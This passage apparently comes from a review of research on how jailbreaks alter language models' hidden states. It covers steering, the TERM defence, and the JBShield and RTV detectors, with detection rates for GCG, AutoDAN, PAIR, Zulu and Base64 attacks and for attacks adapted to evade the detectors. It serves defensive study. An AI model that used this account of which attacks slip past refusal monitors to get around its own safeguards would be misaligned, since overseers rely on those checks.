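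Even a steered harmless request has an unusual hidden state, because its refusal signal matches that of a harmful request while the rest of the state still represents a harmless one. The later layers may never have received this combination during training, so the reply may reflect how the model handles unfamiliar inputs.

Steering may push hidden states outside the range that real prompts produce. Gao and colleagues' random pushes, which eventually produced broken English, are an extreme case. Qwen's exam accuracy fell by 16 percentage points under Ball and colleagues' steering, which may be a milder sign of this. Researchers could reduce the problem by reporting where steered states lie compared with those of real prompts. Yu and colleagues' restoration experiment carries less of this risk because the refusal signal stays within its usual range.

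A defence's success rate can hide damage to the model's replies. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* describes a defence that bypasses layers whose hidden states a classifier rates as more than 70% likely to come from a jailbreak. The defence stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and left the replies to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact. However, the researchers counted disrupted output as a success, so the 78 may include broken replies as well as refusals. The result on harmless prompts doesn't rule this out, because the defence probably bypassed fewer layers on those prompts.

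An intervention can also restore refusal without using a refusal direction. The defence in *TERM* weakens or reverses one layer's updates to the hidden state when the model's attention becomes unusually spread out. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised the average share of jailbreaks blocked across seven attacks from 38% to 97%, while wrongful refusals fell from 5.6% to 1.4%. When the researchers later compared the hidden states with a refusal direction, GCG prompts had moved towards it and harmless prompts away from it. This is further evidence that movement along the direction and refusal go together, but the method changes too much else to show that the movement caused the change in refusals.

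### What can two-dimensional plots show?

*TERM* also plots seven families of jailbreak with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep each point's nearest neighbours close to it on the page. The plots show how easily a picture of hidden-state geometry can change. Unlike PCA, t-SNE doesn't use fixed axes, and the distances between separate clusters may mean little.

They made four plots, each with a different set of harmless prompts: simple instructions, school mathematics problems, general chat requests, and a mixture. The arrangement of the jailbreaks changed with the harmless set, even though the harmless prompts can't have changed the jailbreaks' vectors. Someone who saw only one plot could therefore mistake an effect of the harmless prompts for a property of jailbreaks.

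In all four plots, the jailbreaks spread over several regions. Some families formed their own clusters, while others overlapped with each other or lay close to harmless prompts. No single region contained all the jailbreaks and excluded the harmless prompts.

Jailbreaks could still have a direction in common. The seven families could form separate clusters because they differ in thousands of coordinates, yet all have a low value on the one coordinate that controls refusal. The researchers describe their plots as qualitative and acknowledge that the plots can't show whether a shared safety direction exists.

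The researchers also measured the shift differently from other studies. Each point in the plots is the update that one layer adds to the hidden state, averaged over up to the first eight steps of the reply, and the researchers didn't add a chat template. Plots of the hidden state at the end of a chat template could look different.

### Do detectors based on hidden states work?

If jailbreaks shift the hidden state in recognisable ways, a detector could look for the shift and block the prompt. Developers are testing this idea on closed models too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that new kinds of probe detect requests for help with cyberattacks better than simple linear probes do. Jailbreaks remained difficult to detect, and every method tested missed more than 1% of the attacks.

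JBShield is a detector that uses two directions. The toxic direction $v_t$ is the main direction of difference between harmful and harmless prompts. The jailbreak direction $v_j$ is the main direction of difference between jailbroken prompts and the plain harmful requests behind them, so it is close in spirit to a jailbreak vector. For a new prompt with hidden state $h$, JBShield computes

$$s_t = \cos\big(h - \mu_{\text{harmless}},\, v_t\big), \qquad s_j = \cos\big(h - \mu_{\text{harmful}},\, v_j\big)$$

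The method takes each score from its own layer and flags the prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. This is meant to catch prompts that look both harmful and jailbroken.

According to *Revisiting JBShield* (May 2026), JBShield catches 91% to 100% of prompts from eight common kinds of jailbreak on Llama 3 8B, and 77% of PAIR prompts. It needs 30 examples of each kind to compute its jailbreak direction, and it assumes that the defender knows which kind to expect. In the same paper, attacks adapted to JBShield succeeded 46% of the time on average.

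#### The rebuilt detector

The researchers then built a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures the cosine between the hidden state and a refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens, which gives a list $f$ of 15 numbers. Instead of asking whether these numbers look harmful, RTV asks whether they look unusual. It uses the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(f) = \sqrt{(f - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f - \mu)}$$

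Here $\mu$ is the average list for a group of ordinary prompts, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each of the 15 numbers varies and how they vary together. If two of the numbers normally rise and fall together, a prompt with one high and one low gets a large distance, even when each value is normal by itself.

RTV measures a prompt's distance from harmless prompts and from plain harmful prompts, and flags the prompt if the smaller distance is above a threshold. The researchers set the threshold to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts. RTV needs no examples of jailbreaks.

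The table compares the share of jailbreak prompts that the two detectors catch, for a selection of attacks on Llama 3 8B.

| Attack | JBShield | RTV |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |
| Translation into Zulu | 99% | 100% |
| Base64 encoding | 97% | 100% |
| Suffixes adapted to JBShield | about 0% | 100% |

RTV caught all 164 of the adapted prompts, with an AUROC of 0.99. It caught 81% of them at a stricter threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts. The best attack designed with full knowledge of RTV succeeded on 7% of requests and needed about 13 times as many search steps as the attack on JBShield.

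#### Do adapted attacks always leave unusual hidden states?

The researchers argue that adapted attacks leave traces elsewhere in the model. The median distance was 7.1 for prompts adapted to JBShield, compared with 2.7 for both harmless and plain harmful prompts. At layer 18, the adapted prompts lay between the harmless and plain harmful prompts, but by layer 32 they had moved towards the harmful ones, a change that a detector reading only one layer would miss.

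The paper attributes RTV's resistance to a conflict between the attacker's aims, since weakening refusal and looking harmless require moving the hidden state in opposite directions. This is doubtful because harmless prompts normally have a weak refusal signal, so weakening the signal should make a request look more like them. The paper also defines its refusal direction as the harmful average minus the harmless one, but reports positive values for harmless prompts and negative ones for harmful prompts, the reverse of what that definition implies. The detector's results don't depend on the sign, and may simply reflect how hard it is to make 15 related measurements look normal at once.

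The claim applies less well to PAIR and AutoDAN. Both attacks produce fluent prompts, and the model's hidden states on these prompts often look ordinary enough that RTV misses them. Optimised suffixes and encoded requests are unusual text, so it is less surprising that they also produce unusual hidden states.

The researchers measured RTV's false alarms on harmless prompts from the same general instruction set they had used to calibrate it. A harmless question in Zulu or Base64 could look as unusual as a harmful one, and testing such questions would show whether RTV detects jailbreaks or only unfamiliar formats.

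A jailbreak detector can also be useful without revealing much about whether the model will refuse. RTV and JBShield are designed to flag every attempt, including those that the model would have refused anyway. Researchers could learn more about refusal by comparing RTV's distances for successful and failed attempts by the same attack.
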